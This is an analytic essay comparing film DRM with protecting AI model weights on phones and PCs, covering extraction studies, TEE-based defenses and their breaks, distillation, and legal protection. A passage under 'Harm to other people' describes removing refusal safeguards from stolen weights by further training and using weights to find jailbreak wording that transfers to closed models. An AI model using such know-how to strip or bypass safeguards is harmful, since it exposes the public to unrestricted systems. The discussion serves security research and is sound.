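Critics of DRM, such as Doctorow, argue that it fails because copies circulate anyway. On this view, DRM mainly inconveniences paying customers, as happened to PowerDVD's customers when they replaced their PCs. The leaks described above strengthen the argument, since even perfect DRM would not have stopped most of them.

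Defenders of DRM argue that its purpose is to increase sales, which it can do without stopping every copy. If saving a film from Netflix were as easy as saving a photograph, many subscribers might do it and cancel. With DRM, they have to find a pirate site and put up with its risks.

Two studies have tried to measure how DRM affects sales. Laurina Zhang compared digital music sales before and after the major record companies abandoned DRM between 2007 and 2009. She found that removing it increased sales by about 10% overall, by about 30% for less popular albums and not at all for the most popular. William Volckmann (2024) studied PC games protected by Denuvo, a DRM system. He estimated that a game lost about 20% of its revenue on average if people broke the protection very early, but almost nothing if it held for 12 weeks.

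These results are compatible. Most of the music was already on sale on unprotected CDs, so DRM on downloads prevented little copying while making the downloads less useful. A new game had no unprotected edition, and most of its sales came in the first weeks. A film on a streaming service also has no unprotected edition, but copies of popular films often appear too soon for DRM to provide 12 weeks of protection. Neither study measured films, and Volckmann had to estimate sales from the number of user reviews.

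Streaming services also use DRM because rights owners usually require it for premium films. A service that refused would have fewer films to sell, even if its refusal had no effect on piracy. The Princeton post similarly argued that HDCP was less a security system than a way to shape the electronics market. Manufacturers needed a license to make equipment that worked with everyone else's, even after the master key leaked.

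This helps explain why DRM has lasted through so many breaks, but it is weak evidence that DRM reduces piracy. A company that ships its own AI model has no studio to satisfy, so it would have to justify the cost of protection by how much copying the protection delays or prevents.

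## How AI models on phones and PCs are protected today

Many app developers have shipped models without protection. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. It found 1,468 apps that ran a model on the phone, and 602 of those (41%) stored it as a plain file. Anyone could copy such a model by downloading the app and unpacking it.

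Most of these models did one job, such as recognizing a face or reading a bank card. The ones the researchers describe individually ranged from 60 kilobytes to 20 megabytes. Small models could still be worth stealing. Face++, which supplies face-recognition software, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a license that let an app use its models offline.

The researchers could not inspect every file by hand, so they used entropy to find the encrypted ones. Entropy measures how evenly a file uses the 256 possible values of a byte. If p(b) is the share of the file's bytes that have the value b, the entropy is

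H = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b), summed over all 256 values.

Entropy (H) reaches its maximum of 8 if every value is equally common. Encryption makes a file look random, so encrypted models score very close to 8. Unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers counted a model as encrypted if it scored at least 7.99 and was not just a compressed file, since compression also raises entropy.

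Only 26% of the Google Play apps with models encrypted them, compared with 59% and 66% in the Chinese stores. Part of the difference may arise because many of the Chinese apps used models from specialist suppliers such as SenseTime, whose business depends on selling models. More than 79% of apps built on SenseTime's software had encrypted models, compared with about 20% of those built on Google's TensorFlow.

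### Why encrypting the file was not enough

An app has to decrypt its model before running it. Without protected hardware, the weights are then in ordinary memory, as were the decrypted films that Livshits and Mikityuk copied from Chrome.

Sun and colleagues tested how easily a phone's owner could copy them. They selected 82 apps with encrypted models and got the model to run in 29 of them. Many of the others required a local bank account or phone number. They recovered the decrypted model from 18 of the 29 apps. (The paper gives this as 66%, but 18 out of 29 is 62%.)

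The researchers deliberately kept their method simple, so a more skilled attacker would probably have recovered more. However, 29 is a small sample, and they chose the Chinese apps partly because their models were popular, so 62% is not a reliable estimate for encrypted models in general.

Recovering a popular model also exposed many apps at once. The 18 recovered models appeared, with the same protection, in 347 apps. Another 602 apps used no encryption, so a device owner could copy models from 949 of the 1,468 apps, nearly two thirds, without advanced skills.

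Some developers added extra protection. One loan app encrypted its models individually, packed them into a single file and encrypted that file again, but the phone still had to remove every layer of encryption before it could use them. The developers of a malware detector left its model unencrypted but hid the format of its input data, assuming that nobody could use the model without it. The researchers recovered that format from the running app too.

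A dishonest developer might not need to decrypt a model to use it. Suppliers' software often checked for a license before unlocking a model, but app developers shipped the license file unprotected. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies used the same license, including one that 12 companies shared. Some of that sharing may have been legitimate, but the supplier of an offline license has no good way to tell.

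The researchers contacted 12 companies whose models they had obtained, and five replied. One had not known that its model could leak. Two said they had no practical way to prevent leaks, and one of those was waiting for hardware that could keep the model securely encrypted.

### Later measurements

Later studies confirm that encrypted models can be recovered, but they disagree about how easily. *NeuroDeX* (2025) reports that DeMistify, a tool that automatically extracts models from apps, ran 82.73% of them. In contrast, in a pilot study for *THEMIS* (2025), a system for watermarking models already on phones, an existing method of extracting models from memory failed on nearly half of the encrypted ones.

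The pilot study gives two reasons for the failures. Some apps used decryption functions that the tool did not recognize, so it captured invalid data. Other models were extracted without information needed to use them, such as the input format. Both problems make it harder to collect models from thousands of apps automatically, but they are much less of an obstacle to someone who wants one particular model and has time to study the app. *THEMIS* dealt with the missing information by observing what the app passed to its model.

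Converting a model into program code also offers only limited protection. It removes the recognizable model file, but *NeuroDeX* is a tool for turning such programs back into models.

*A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) found 1,883 models in iPhone apps, of which 17.63%, or about 332, had a publicly available counterpart. A developer gains little by hiding a model that is nearly identical to a free one. But if the developer has trained a free model further, the changes may be valuable, and the public version helps an attacker recover them.

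### Models that come with the phone or PC

Operating systems and browsers now include models too. Google supplies Gemini Nano, a small language model, for Android and Chrome. Apple has its own language model on recent iPhones, iPads and Macs, and Microsoft installs small ones on Copilot+ PCs, Windows machines with a fast AI processor.

These devices also contain many smaller models, which researchers have studied more closely. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple's operating systems for *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*. The models do tasks such as filtering text messages, predicting when a battery should finish charging and recognizing hand gestures. The researchers could read the weights in 368 of the files and bundles (32%) without decrypting anything. They converted 155 compiled models into a form that anyone can run with Apple's public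 developer tools.

The other 68% were not necessarily encrypted. For compiled models, the main test looked for weights stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers, so it could miss unencrypted weights in a more compact format. It could also overcount, because it accepted 43 blocks of data, about half of the total by size, based on samples where every number was the same. Excluding those blocks reduces the readable weights of this kind from 370 megabytes to 177.

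Many of these files came from system software that anyone can download from Apple, so a person could copy the models without owning an iPhone. Apple also puts identical copies on different devices. All 22 AI models on the iPad that were stored in one common format exactly matched the iPhone versions.

Apple does protect its system models against changes by storing them on a sealed part of the disk, which the device checks when it starts. This protects the owner from an altered model but does not keep the weights secret. The protection against changes also has limits. On a test device whose security they had already disabled, Agyemang and colleagues edited 16 bytes of a model that predicts whom the user will contact, which changed its answer for seven of eight test inputs.

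The researchers reported a crash and two leaks of internal information to Apple, which replied that none crossed a security boundary. They did not ask about copying the weights, but Apple left the weights of so many models readable that it seems not to consider these models worth hiding. A competitor would gain little, for example, from a model that controls when a phone stops charging.

*Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes how its researchers recovered a model from the stored files of SafetyCore, the Android component Google uses to classify content on the phone. They did not have to capture the model while it ran. The paper adds that encrypting the file would not have stopped someone with full control of the phone, who could wait for the software to decrypt and load the model.

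A company has more reason to protect a language model than a battery predictor, but the language model is also harder to protect. TrustZone, the usual basis for TEEs on phones, typically gives the secure side only 10 to 32 megabytes of memory. A model with 3 billion weights at four bits each needs 1,500 megabytes, about 47 times the top of that range, so the whole model can't fit in a typical TrustZone TEE. Unless the phone's manufacturer has added another form of isolation, the weights are probably in ordinary memory when the model runs, even if the stored file is well encrypted.

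Other language models need no secrecy because their developers have released the weights. *FlexServe* (2026), a design for running language models securely on phones, lists Llama, Phi-4, Qwen3 and Gemma as models that developers can use on mobile devices. Google's Gemma 4 family includes two versions intended for phones, according to *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

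Google and Microsoft each give away some small models and keep others proprietary. Someone who stole Gemini Nano would gain only what it does better than Gemma, which is free. Free films don't limit a studio's losses from piracy in the same way, because they aren't substitutes for the film people want to see.

### Keeping part of a model in the TEE

Most research on protecting models tries to get around the limits of the TEE by protecting only part of the model. A neural network is made up of linear and non-linear layers. Linear layers multiply their input by the weights and add up the results, which accounts for nearly all the computation. The non-linear layers between them apply a simple rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Phones and PCs do the multiplication quickly on a graphics processor (GPU) or a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for AI models. TEEs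 usually have no access to either.

Running the whole model in the TEE can therefore make it up to 50 times slower. Partial designs put only the parts considered sensitive in the TEE and run the rest on the GPU. *ShadowNet*, for example, describes "securely outsourcing the heavy linear layers" to processors the developer does not trust. It disguises those layers' weights before sending them out.

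Protection is meant to leave an attacker no better off than someone who can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether five partial designs achieved this, using 12 combinations of three image-recognition networks and four image datasets.

The attack relied on the fact that developers usually take a public model and train it further on private data. The attacker could download a similar public model, copy in the weights that the partial design had left exposed, and then train the result on the protected model's answers to a small number of questions, fewer than 1% of the number of examples in the original training data.

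A simple way to see why this works is to write the private weights as

W = W₀ + Δ,

where W₀ is the public model's weights and Δ is the change made by the private training. For the exposed layers, the attacker already has W. For the hidden ones, the attacker has W₀ and lacks only Δ. If the extra training changed those layers only slightly, W₀ is already a good guess.

The table gives the accuracy of the attacker's copy as a multiple of what the same attacker achieved against a fully protected model.

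| Design | What stays in the TEE | Attacker's relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear layers, with the other weights disguised | 4.28 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 4.03 |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 3.92 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights, and the non-linear layers | 3.91 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers, with the others scaled | 3.76 |
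| Full protection | The whole model | 1.00 |

In one of the 12 combinations, the original model recognized 82% of pictures drawn from 100 categories. The attacker's copies recognized 70% to 79% when one of the five partial designs protected the model, and 15% when the model was fully protected.

ShadowNet did no better than leaving the model unprotected. Zhang and colleagues could recover 95% of the weights it disguised. SOTER did best of the five, but it kept the most layers in the TEE, which made it slower.

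These results are strong evidence against the designs as published, because Zhang and colleagues tested each one with the settings its own developers recommended. The attacker's copies gave answers similar to those of the original models, which would be enough for a competitor that wanted a working product, but the results do not show that the attacker recovered every weight exactly. The gap would narrow if the attacker could ask more questions, since full protection does not prevent distillation.

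### Why protecting a bit more does not help much

A developer could respond by moving more layers into the TEE. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the computation had to move there before the model was as hard to steal as a fully protected one. When they moved layers starting from the last and working backward, 82% had to move on average. The other approaches they could adjust required 91% to 95%.

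The amount of computation that needed protection also varied unpredictably. For one network, protecting 39% was enough with two of the image datasets, but the other two required 100%. A developer could find the right amount only by repeatedly attacking its own model under different settings.

The cost is easy to estimate. If a TEE is 30 times slower than a GPU, the figure that Zhang and colleagues take from earlier work, and a share f of the computation runs in the TEE, the running time compared with an unprotected model is

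(1 − f) + 30f = 1 + 29f.

With f at 82%, the model takes about 25 times as long. A developer willing to accept that delay might as well protect the whole model, which takes 30 times as long by the same estimate.

Zhang and colleagues say the problem arises because developers train the whole model on private data before deciding which parts to hide. By then, training has changed weights in every layer, so every exposed layer reveals something.

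### Adding private parts to a public model

Their alternative, TEESlice, separates the two kinds of weights before training. It leaves a public model's weights unchanged, adds small private pieces called slices, and trains the slices on the private data. Each slice is about 18 times smaller than the public layer it accompanies. During training, TEESlice scores each slice by how much it contributes and keeps removing the least useful ones as long as the model remains accurate enough.

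On the device, the private slices and the non-linear layers run in the TEE. The GPU runs the public model's linear layers, whose weights anyone can download.

An attacker who watched the data passing between the TEE and the GPU could still learn about the slices, so TEESlice hides that data with random numbers. Suppose a linear layer multiplies its input by 3, and the input is 5. The TEE adds a random number, say 9, and sends the GPU 14. The GPU returns 3 × 14 = 42. The TEE has already worked out that 3 × 9 = 27, so it subtracts 27 and gets 15, which is the correct answer for 5. The GPU never sees the 5. In general, if g is the linear layer, h the real input and r the random number,

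g(h + r) − g(r) = g(h).

The real system does this with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, so the masked value reveals nothing about the input. Non-linear layers have to stay in the TEE because the masking works only for linear ones. The TEE can also occasionally check that the GPU's results are correct, using a test that takes much less computation than repeating the multiplication.

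TEESlice reduced the attacker's relative accuracy to 1.23, close to the 1.00 of full protection. On average, less than 5% of the computation had to run in the TEE. On a PC with an SGX processor, models protected by TEESlice ran 1.4 to 12 times slower than unprotected ones, while fully protected models ran 37 to 76 times slower.

Zhang and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy. The average loss was small, but in one case the share of pictures recognized fell from 79.9% to 76.8%, which a developer might notice. They assumed that the TEE was secure and did not consider side-channel attacks, although researchers had repeatedly extracted secrets from SGX. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) cites *HyperTheft* (2024), a paper about stealing weights from networks in TEEs by watching how their encrypted memory changes.

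TEESlice suits a developer that adds its own training to a public model such as Gemma, because only the developer's additions have to be hidden. It would be of little use to a company that trained its whole model itself and wants to keep all of it secret, because there would be no public part to run on the GPU.

### Disguised weights in language models

Researchers have also applied partial protection to language models, again by disguising the weights used outside the TEE. *Game of Arrows* (2025) reports that the lightweight disguises in existing designs all shared a weakness related to the direction of the weights.

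SOTER hides a layer by multiplying all its weights by a secret number. If a row of weights is (3, 4) and the secret number is 7, the disguised row is (21, 28). If each row is drawn as an arrow, the disguised one is seven times as long but points in the same direction. Someone who has the public model that the developer started from can therefore match disguised rows to public ones by looking for arrows that point in nearly the same direction.

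Stronger disguises exist, but they take more computation, and the point of partial protection is to save computation.

### Protecting the whole model and its processor

Partial designs would be unnecessary if the TEE could use the fast processor. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built on a Rockchip processor that runs Android and has an NPU.

ASGARD does not put the model in TrustZone. It uses a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating system and can divide a device into separate virtual machines. Android already had one called pKVM, which could protect a virtual machine's memory from the rest of Android but left the NPU under Android's control. ASGARD runs the model in a protected virtual machine and gives that machine direct control of the NPU:

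1. The developer sends the model to the protected virtual machine.
2. When an app needs an answer, the hypervisor takes the NPU away from Android and gives it to the virtual machine.
3. The NPU runs the model, using memory that Android cannot read.
4. The hypervisor resets the NPU, so that no weights remain in it, and returns it to Android.

The app receives only the answer. The arrangement resembles Widevine's secure video path.

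ASGARD added 2% to the running time of MobileNetV1, a small image-recognition model. ShadowNet, which Moon and colleagues simulated on the same hardware, took more than four times as long as ASGARD, mainly because it repeatedly disguised data and moved it in and out of the TEE.

Protection slowed other models more. An NPU cannot perform every operation, so it sometimes hands work back to the main processor, and each handover passes through Android and back. For one small language model, these delays added 34% to the running time. Moon and colleagues reduced this to 3% by rearranging the calculation so that the main processor could do several of these operations together, which cut the number of exits from the protected machine from 38 to 20.

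| Model | What it does | Extra running time after this change |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | Recognizes images | 1.4% |
| InceptionV3 | Recognizes images | 2.6% |
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | Finds objects in images | −1.4% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 | Finds objects in images | 0.9% |
| Lite Transformer encoder | Processes text | 6.1% |
| Lite Transformer decoder | Generates text | 3.3% |

One model ran slightly faster with protection than without it, because the new order of operations saved more time than the protection cost. (The figure for MobileNetV1 differs from the 2% above because it comes from a separate measurement.)

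These results show that protecting a whole model doesn't have to be slow, but the models were tiny by current standards. The virtual machine had 512 megabytes of memory, about a third of what a 3-billion-weight language model needs, and the text test used only 16 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A large language model would also occupy the memory and the NPU for much longer while other apps waited for them.

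ASGARD is designed to stop software attacks, not physical ones. It does not encrypt the weights in memory, so an owner who could read the memory chips directly might recover the weights. Moon and colleagues expect Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture, which encrypts protected memory, to prevent this once devices support it.

A more immediate problem is that software in TrustZone can read all the memory on these processors, including ASGARD's, so ASGARD could not have kept a model secret on a phone with the same flaw as the Xiaomi Redmi described earlier. Before sending the model, the developer would also need proof that the phone was running the genuine hypervisor, much as CyberLink's server checked PowerDVD.

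*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) describes a new AI processor that encrypts a model's weights whenever they leave the chip. An attacker who reads the memory gets only encrypted data, even with complete control of the rest of the device. General-purpose memory encryption can slow a processor considerably, but GuardNN uses the predictable order in which an AI processor reads weights to reduce the slowdown, which was about 3% on a prototype. Because it needs new chips, it can't protect models on phones that people already own.

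### How models compare with films

Most of these arrangements have a close equivalent in media DRM.

| How the model is protected | Closest equivalent in DRM | What the device's owner can copy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain file | Netflix's unencrypted audio | The stored file | 41% of the apps in the 2020 study |
| Encrypted file, with the key hidden in software | Widevine L3 | The key, or the weights while the model runs | The encrypted models in the same study |
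| Key in the TEE, weights in ordinary memory | Widevine L2 | The weights while the model runs | A model delivered with Android's DRM functions |
| Part of the model in the TEE | None | The exposed weights, and often enough to rebuild the rest | ShadowNet, SOTER |
| Whole model and its processor protected | Widevine L1 | Only the answers, unless the protection has a flaw | ASGARD, GuardNN |

Storing the key in secure hardware stops someone from decrypting a stolen file on another computer, but the weights are unprotected while the model runs, as decrypted video is under Widevine L2. Matching L1 would require a protected path to the AI processor, and that path would need much faster memory access than decoding a film does.

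Partial protection of a model has no good equivalent in media DRM. Hiding every fifth layer of a model may reduce the accuracy of an attacker's copy by only a few percentage points, because the attacker can reconstruct the missing layers from a similar public model. A film can't be reconstructed this way, so a copy missing every fifth minute would be nearly worthless.

ASGARD and GuardNN are research prototypes. Moon and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers had not adopted the earlier TEE-based designs, mostly because TrustZone has too little memory and no access to the fast processors. Huang and colleagues concluded in 2026 that the available defenses were still partial and had significant drawbacks. Their survey also found that many published attacks depend on strong assumptions about how an app uses its model, so they may not all work on a given product. But the simplest attack, reading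 the decrypted weights from ordinary memory, requires only that the owner control the device.

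## Where a model differs from a film

Widevine L1 keeps a film in protected hardware from decryption to display. ASGARD gave small AI models a similar protected path, but a language model needs one that can carry far more data than a film requires.

### The path through the device

A 4K film streamed at 16 megabits a second brings the phone 2 megabytes of compressed video every second. A language model produces its answer one token at a time. If it is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its weights for every token, the phone has to read all of them from memory each time. With w weights of b bytes each and r tokens a second, the phone reads

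w × b × r

bytes a second. For 4 billion weights at half a byte (four bits) each and 20 tokens a second, this comes to 40 gigabytes, or 20,000 times as much as the film.

| What the protected path has to carry | Data per second |
|---|---|
| A compressed 4K film | 2 megabytes |
| The same film after decoding, at 24 frames a second | About 300 megabytes |
| The weights of the 4-billion-weight model, at 20 tokens a second | 40 gigabytes |

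The factor of 20,000 overstates the difference, because the secure video path also has to protect the decoded frames. But the model still needs more than 130 times as much data as those frames.

A phone can easily decrypt a film as it plays, but it would struggle to keep a model's weights encrypted in memory and decrypt them for every token. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that decrypting 8 gigabytes of weights took 0.9 seconds on a Rockchip processor. At that speed, decrypting a 2-gigabyte model for every token would limit output to about four tokens a second, even if the calculations took no time. The weights therefore have to stay decrypted in protected memory while the model runs, unless the device has special hardware such as GuardNN's.

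A video decoder does one fixed job, but the NPU that runs a model is programmable, and a hostile program could make it copy the weights into ordinary memory. A secure path for models therefore has to control which programs the NPU runs as well as where the data goes. Manufacturers usually leave the NPU under the main operating system's control because ordinary apps use it for jobs such as improving photographs.

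Wang and colleagues nevertheless ran language models with up to 8 billion weights entirely inside TrustZone. The largest needed about 8 gigabytes, while phones have at most 24 gigabytes for everything. Reserving so much memory permanently would leave too little for other apps, but preparing it from scratch for each question added 11.6 seconds before the first token. Their system reduces the delay as follows:

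1. The TEE borrows a block of ordinary memory and blocks the main operating system from reading it.
2. It loads the weights in the order the model uses them, so the first layers can start work while it is still decrypting later ones.
3. A small driver in the TEE, with about 1,000 lines of code, takes control of the NPU for each protected job. The full driver, with about 60,000 lines, stays in the main operating system and handles scheduling and power.
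4. After the answer, the TEE erases the weights and returns the memory, but it can keep some of the first layers ready for the next question.

Protection slowed token generation by only 1.3% to 4.9%. In tests with realistic tasks, the wait for the first token was 5% to 28% longer than for an unprotected model that also loaded its weights from storage. For short questions, the wait was several times longer than for an unprotected model already in memory.

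These results suggest that TrustZone's usual limit of 10 to 32 megabytes comes mainly from how manufacturers set it up. But Wang and colleagues tested a development board, not a retail phone, and did not try to stop physical or side-channel attacks. Their design also relies on the TEE to isolate trusted applications from one another, which Xiaomi's Beanpod failed to do. An AI developer could not install the system alone, because it requires changes to the TEE and the phone's operating system.

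A more radical option is to build the weights into the chip. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips from the company Taalas that each run one model permanently, at about 17,000 tokens a second. Such a chip doesn't have to load weights from memory, so there is no stored file to copy. But nobody can update the model, which is a serious drawback in a phone that someone may keep for several years.

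### Answers are not weights

Recording a model's answers does not copy its weights, which never have to leave the protected hardware. Copying a film from the video cable or with a camera pointed at the screen therefore has no direct equivalent for models.

Distillation is a partial way around this. A competitor asks the model many questions, saves the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. At each step, the original model gives every possible next token, t, a probability q(t), and the new model gives it a probability p(t). Training adjusts the new model's weights to reduce

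loss = −Σ q(t) log p(t), summed over all possible tokens.

A competitor who sees only the original model's text has to train the new model as if the original gave each chosen token a probability of 1 and every other token 0. If the competitor can also see that the original gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.08 as the capital of Australia, the new model can learn both the answer and the most likely mistake. A developer can withhold the probabilities by having each token chosen inside the TEE and giving the app only the finished text.

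Distillation can recover much of a model's skill. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also trained smaller public models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 7 billion scored 55.5%. DeepSeek could use R1's written reasoning, so an outsider who saw only final answers would probably do worse.

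A distilled copy has different weights from the original and may fail on kinds of questions the competitor never asked. Distillation also needs enough examples, which is why Zhang and colleagues got only a poor copy of a fully protected image model from a small number of questions.

Collecting examples from a phone takes time but not much money. At 20 tokens a second, one phone would need about 231 days to produce 800,000 answers of 500 tokens each, and 20 phones would need less than two weeks. A company that runs a model on its own servers can notice an account asking hundreds of thousands of questions and close it, but it can't see how many questions someone asks a model on an offline phone.

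Few competitors would have a reason to distill a phone model, that is, to train their own model on its answers, because larger models on servers give better answers to learn from. Distillation matters more because it limits the value of keeping the weights secret. If a competitor can train a nearly equal model this way, stealing the weights saves it only the cost of that training.

### How long stolen weights stay useful

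Revocation can protect a service's next films, but a developer may not replace its model for months. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to protect weights on servers, notes that models in use stay unchanged over millions of requests. A competitor with a stolen copy can run it or train it further at negligible extra cost, and the developer cannot switch it off.

But a stolen model loses value as free models improve. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

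Other estimates are similar but not fully independent. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, uses Epoch AI's index to estimate that the gap has been roughly three to seven months since R1's release. It warns that such indexes test models in simplified conditions, without the software people normally use with them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model was still well ahead. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in August that newer open models could do many of the same programming tasks as the closed models businesses pay for.

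Suppose free models catch up with a closed one L months after its release, and a thief obtains the weights after E months. The theft then gives the thief an advantage for only

L − E months,

or none at all if E is greater than L. With a lead of four months, weights stolen after one month are worth having for three. Weights stolen after six months are worth no more than a free download.

Epoch AI's estimate describes the most capable models, which are mostly far too large for a phone. Nobody appears to publish the same estimate for models that fit on one, where the relevant competitors are free models of similar size. These have improved quickly. RedMonk (2026), a technology analyst firm, reports scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A free model with 7 billion weights scored about 15% in July 2023, and one with 8 billion scored 93% in May 2026. Scores on a well-known test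 can rise faster than general ability, so these results are better evidence that small free models have improved than of how fast they did.

If the four-month lag applies to phones, a general assistant that its developer replaces once a year would have little worth stealing for about two thirds of that year. A phone model no better than Gemma would have no lead even on the day it shipped.

A specialized model can keep its value much longer than a general language model. For example, a face-recognition model trained on private photographs may have no free equivalent, even if general language models improve quickly.

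### Harm to other people

Film piracy mainly costs the film's owners money, but a stolen model can also harm people who have no connection with its developer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that many safeguards are part of the weights, so a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version. For example, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo this. Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford write in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that there is no reliable way to prevent harmful changes to a model once its weights are public.

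Stolen weights might also help someone attack related models. Someone with the weights can calculate how each change to a question affects the answer, which makes it much easier to find wording that defeats the safeguards. In 2023, Zou and colleagues developed such attacks on freely available models and found that they also worked on closed ones, including ChatGPT. A phone model might be especially useful for this if its developer distilled it from a larger server model, because the two could share weaknesses. Researchers would have to test that for each pair of models.

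Both harms depend on what a stolen model offers the thief that free models don't. Anyone can already download Gemma and train away its safeguards, so a stolen phone model of similar ability would add little danger. The argument in *AI Security Priorities* is much stronger for the most capable models, which companies generally keep on servers.

### Keeping the best model on a server

An AI company can keep its best model on its own servers and send customers only the answers, whereas a streaming service has to send the 4K version of a film to a customer's device to show it in 4K. A phone might handle simple requests with a small model and pass harder ones to a large model on a server. This protects the large model better than Widevine's separation of L1 and L3 devices protects 4K video, because a flaw in the phone can't expose weights that are stored only on the server.

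*Structured access* (2022) discusses giving people controlled use of a model instead of a copy. It describes controlling models on users' own computers as "an uphill struggle", because the developer has much less influence over what happens there.

A phone's owner starts with the encrypted weights and the hardware that decrypts them, while a thief who wants weights from a server has to break in first. Servers still have their own risks. *CloakLM* notes that companies run models on rented processors in shared data centers, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* cites a list of 167 security measures for weights, compiled by the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

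Running a model on a server also gives up the advantages of having it on the phone, so developers will keep shipping some models. But they can keep the ones they most need to protect on their servers. A film studio has less choice, because the film it wants to protect is also the one its customers want to watch.

### Tracing a stolen model

A developer could watermark a model's weights much as streaming services watermark films, by dividing the model into blocks, preparing two slightly different versions of each, and giving every phone its own combination. The developer would have to check that all the combinations worked well, since small changes in different layers could add up.

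*Security and Real-time FPGA integration for Learned Image Compression* (2025) proposes a scheme for protecting image-compression models, which it compares to Widevine. The provider marks each client's copy of the weights so that it can trace a leak, then encrypts the copy. When the device needs the weights, an ordinary processor decrypts them with a stored key and passes them to the chip that runs the model. An owner who controlled that processor could copy the weights, much as an owner can copy data that Widevine decrypts and returns to an Android app.

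Watermarks are harder to preserve in a model than in a film. Careless changes to a film usually make it look worse, but a model often still works after small changes throughout its weights. Suppose a watermark sets the same weight to 0.48 in one copy and 0.52 in another. The two owners can average their copies to get 0.50, which carries neither mark and may work just as well. A thief can also train the model further or round its weights, either of which might erase the mark.

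The developer also has to find the copy. People have to be able to watch a pirated film, so an investigator can usually get a copy. A competitor with stolen weights, however, can run them on a private server and show customers only the answers. Some methods can identify a model from its answers, but proving who owns a model does not reveal which device it came from, which *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) cites as a weakness of many existing methods. *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (2022) points out that watermarks do nothing until after the theft, which is also true of films.

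### Whether the law protects weights

Films are clearly copyrighted, but model weights may not be. Henderson and Lemley argue that US copyright law probably does not cover weights, for two reasons. Copyright requires a human author, but an automated training process determines the individual weights. The law also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights serve mainly to make a model function. Copyright does protect compiled software, which is also a list of numbers that few people can read. Henderson and Lemley distinguish it from weights because it comes from code that people wrote.

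Developers often can't rely on copyright in the training data to protect a model, because they don't own that data. The program that runs the model is more likely to qualify for copyright, but a thief can usually replace it with another program.

Section 1201, which Google used against Hadad's extension, applies to measures that protect copyrighted works. Henderson and Lemley focus on models' answers and openly released weights, and do not directly consider encrypted weights on a phone. But if they are right about copyright, breaking encryption that protects only weights might not violate section 1201. A developer might strengthen its position by encrypting copyrighted software together with the weights, but it is unclear whether a court would accept that as a reason to protect the weights too.

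In March 2023, Meta sent DMCA takedown requests to websites with unofficial copies of its Llama model. According to Henderson and Lemley, it eventually gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests.

A customer who extracts a model's weights may break the terms of use, but those terms don't bind a stranger who downloads the copy without agreeing to them. Terms that forbid distillation have the same limit. Henderson and Lemley also think US courts may refuse to enforce such terms, because they would give developers control over answers that copyright doesn't protect. Trade secret law is another possible protection, but in the United States it generally allows people to study a product they lawfully obtained.

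A Chinese court has protected a model under competition law. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, had a model that turned photographs into comic-style pictures, and a rival used the model's structure and weights in its own camera app, B612. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court ruled for Douyin on 31 March 2025 under the law against unfair competition, but not under copyright law. The Supreme People's Court included a case about model weights in its list of typical cases that September, according to National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025). Such lists are meant to help other courts decide consistently.

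The ruling is useful against a company that sells a product containing stolen weights, because such a company can be identified and has a business to lose. It would be much less useful against an anonymous person who posted the weights online.

### Arguments from DRM to models

Researchers have borrowed from media DRM for several years. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends putting signatures in valuable weights and cites DeepMarks, a 2019 system that its developers presented as digital rights management for AI models. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* uses the same term for Nvidia's H100, a data-center processor that can keep weights encrypted outside a verified enclave.

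The H100 is better evidence for protecting models on servers than on phones. A company that rents out processors can lock the building, watch the network and exclude a suspicious customer. *AI Security Priorities* also argues for hardware that protects weights, but it focuses mainly on theft from AI laboratories by powerful adversaries, and hardware that resists intruders can still fail against its own owner.

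There are older arguments against relying on DRM for phones. Doctorow's argument that most people only have to search for a copy applies to weights as well as songs, and *Structured access* is similarly pessimistic about software on users' computers. But both arguments concern whether somebody can eventually get a copy. If free models overtake the stolen one within months, a developer may only need to delay that person, which is much easier.

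The comparison with media DRM is therefore discouraging for a developer whose specialized model must stay secret for years, but less discouraging for one that often replaces a general model. No published study seems to compare how long media DRM and model protection have held up under similar attacks.

### Game consoles

Game consoles provide the strongest evidence that protected hardware can resist attacks by its owners for years. Microsoft launched the Xbox One in November 2013. According to TechSpot, the first public, reproducible breach of its hardware protection came at the RE//verse conference in 2026, more than 12 years later.

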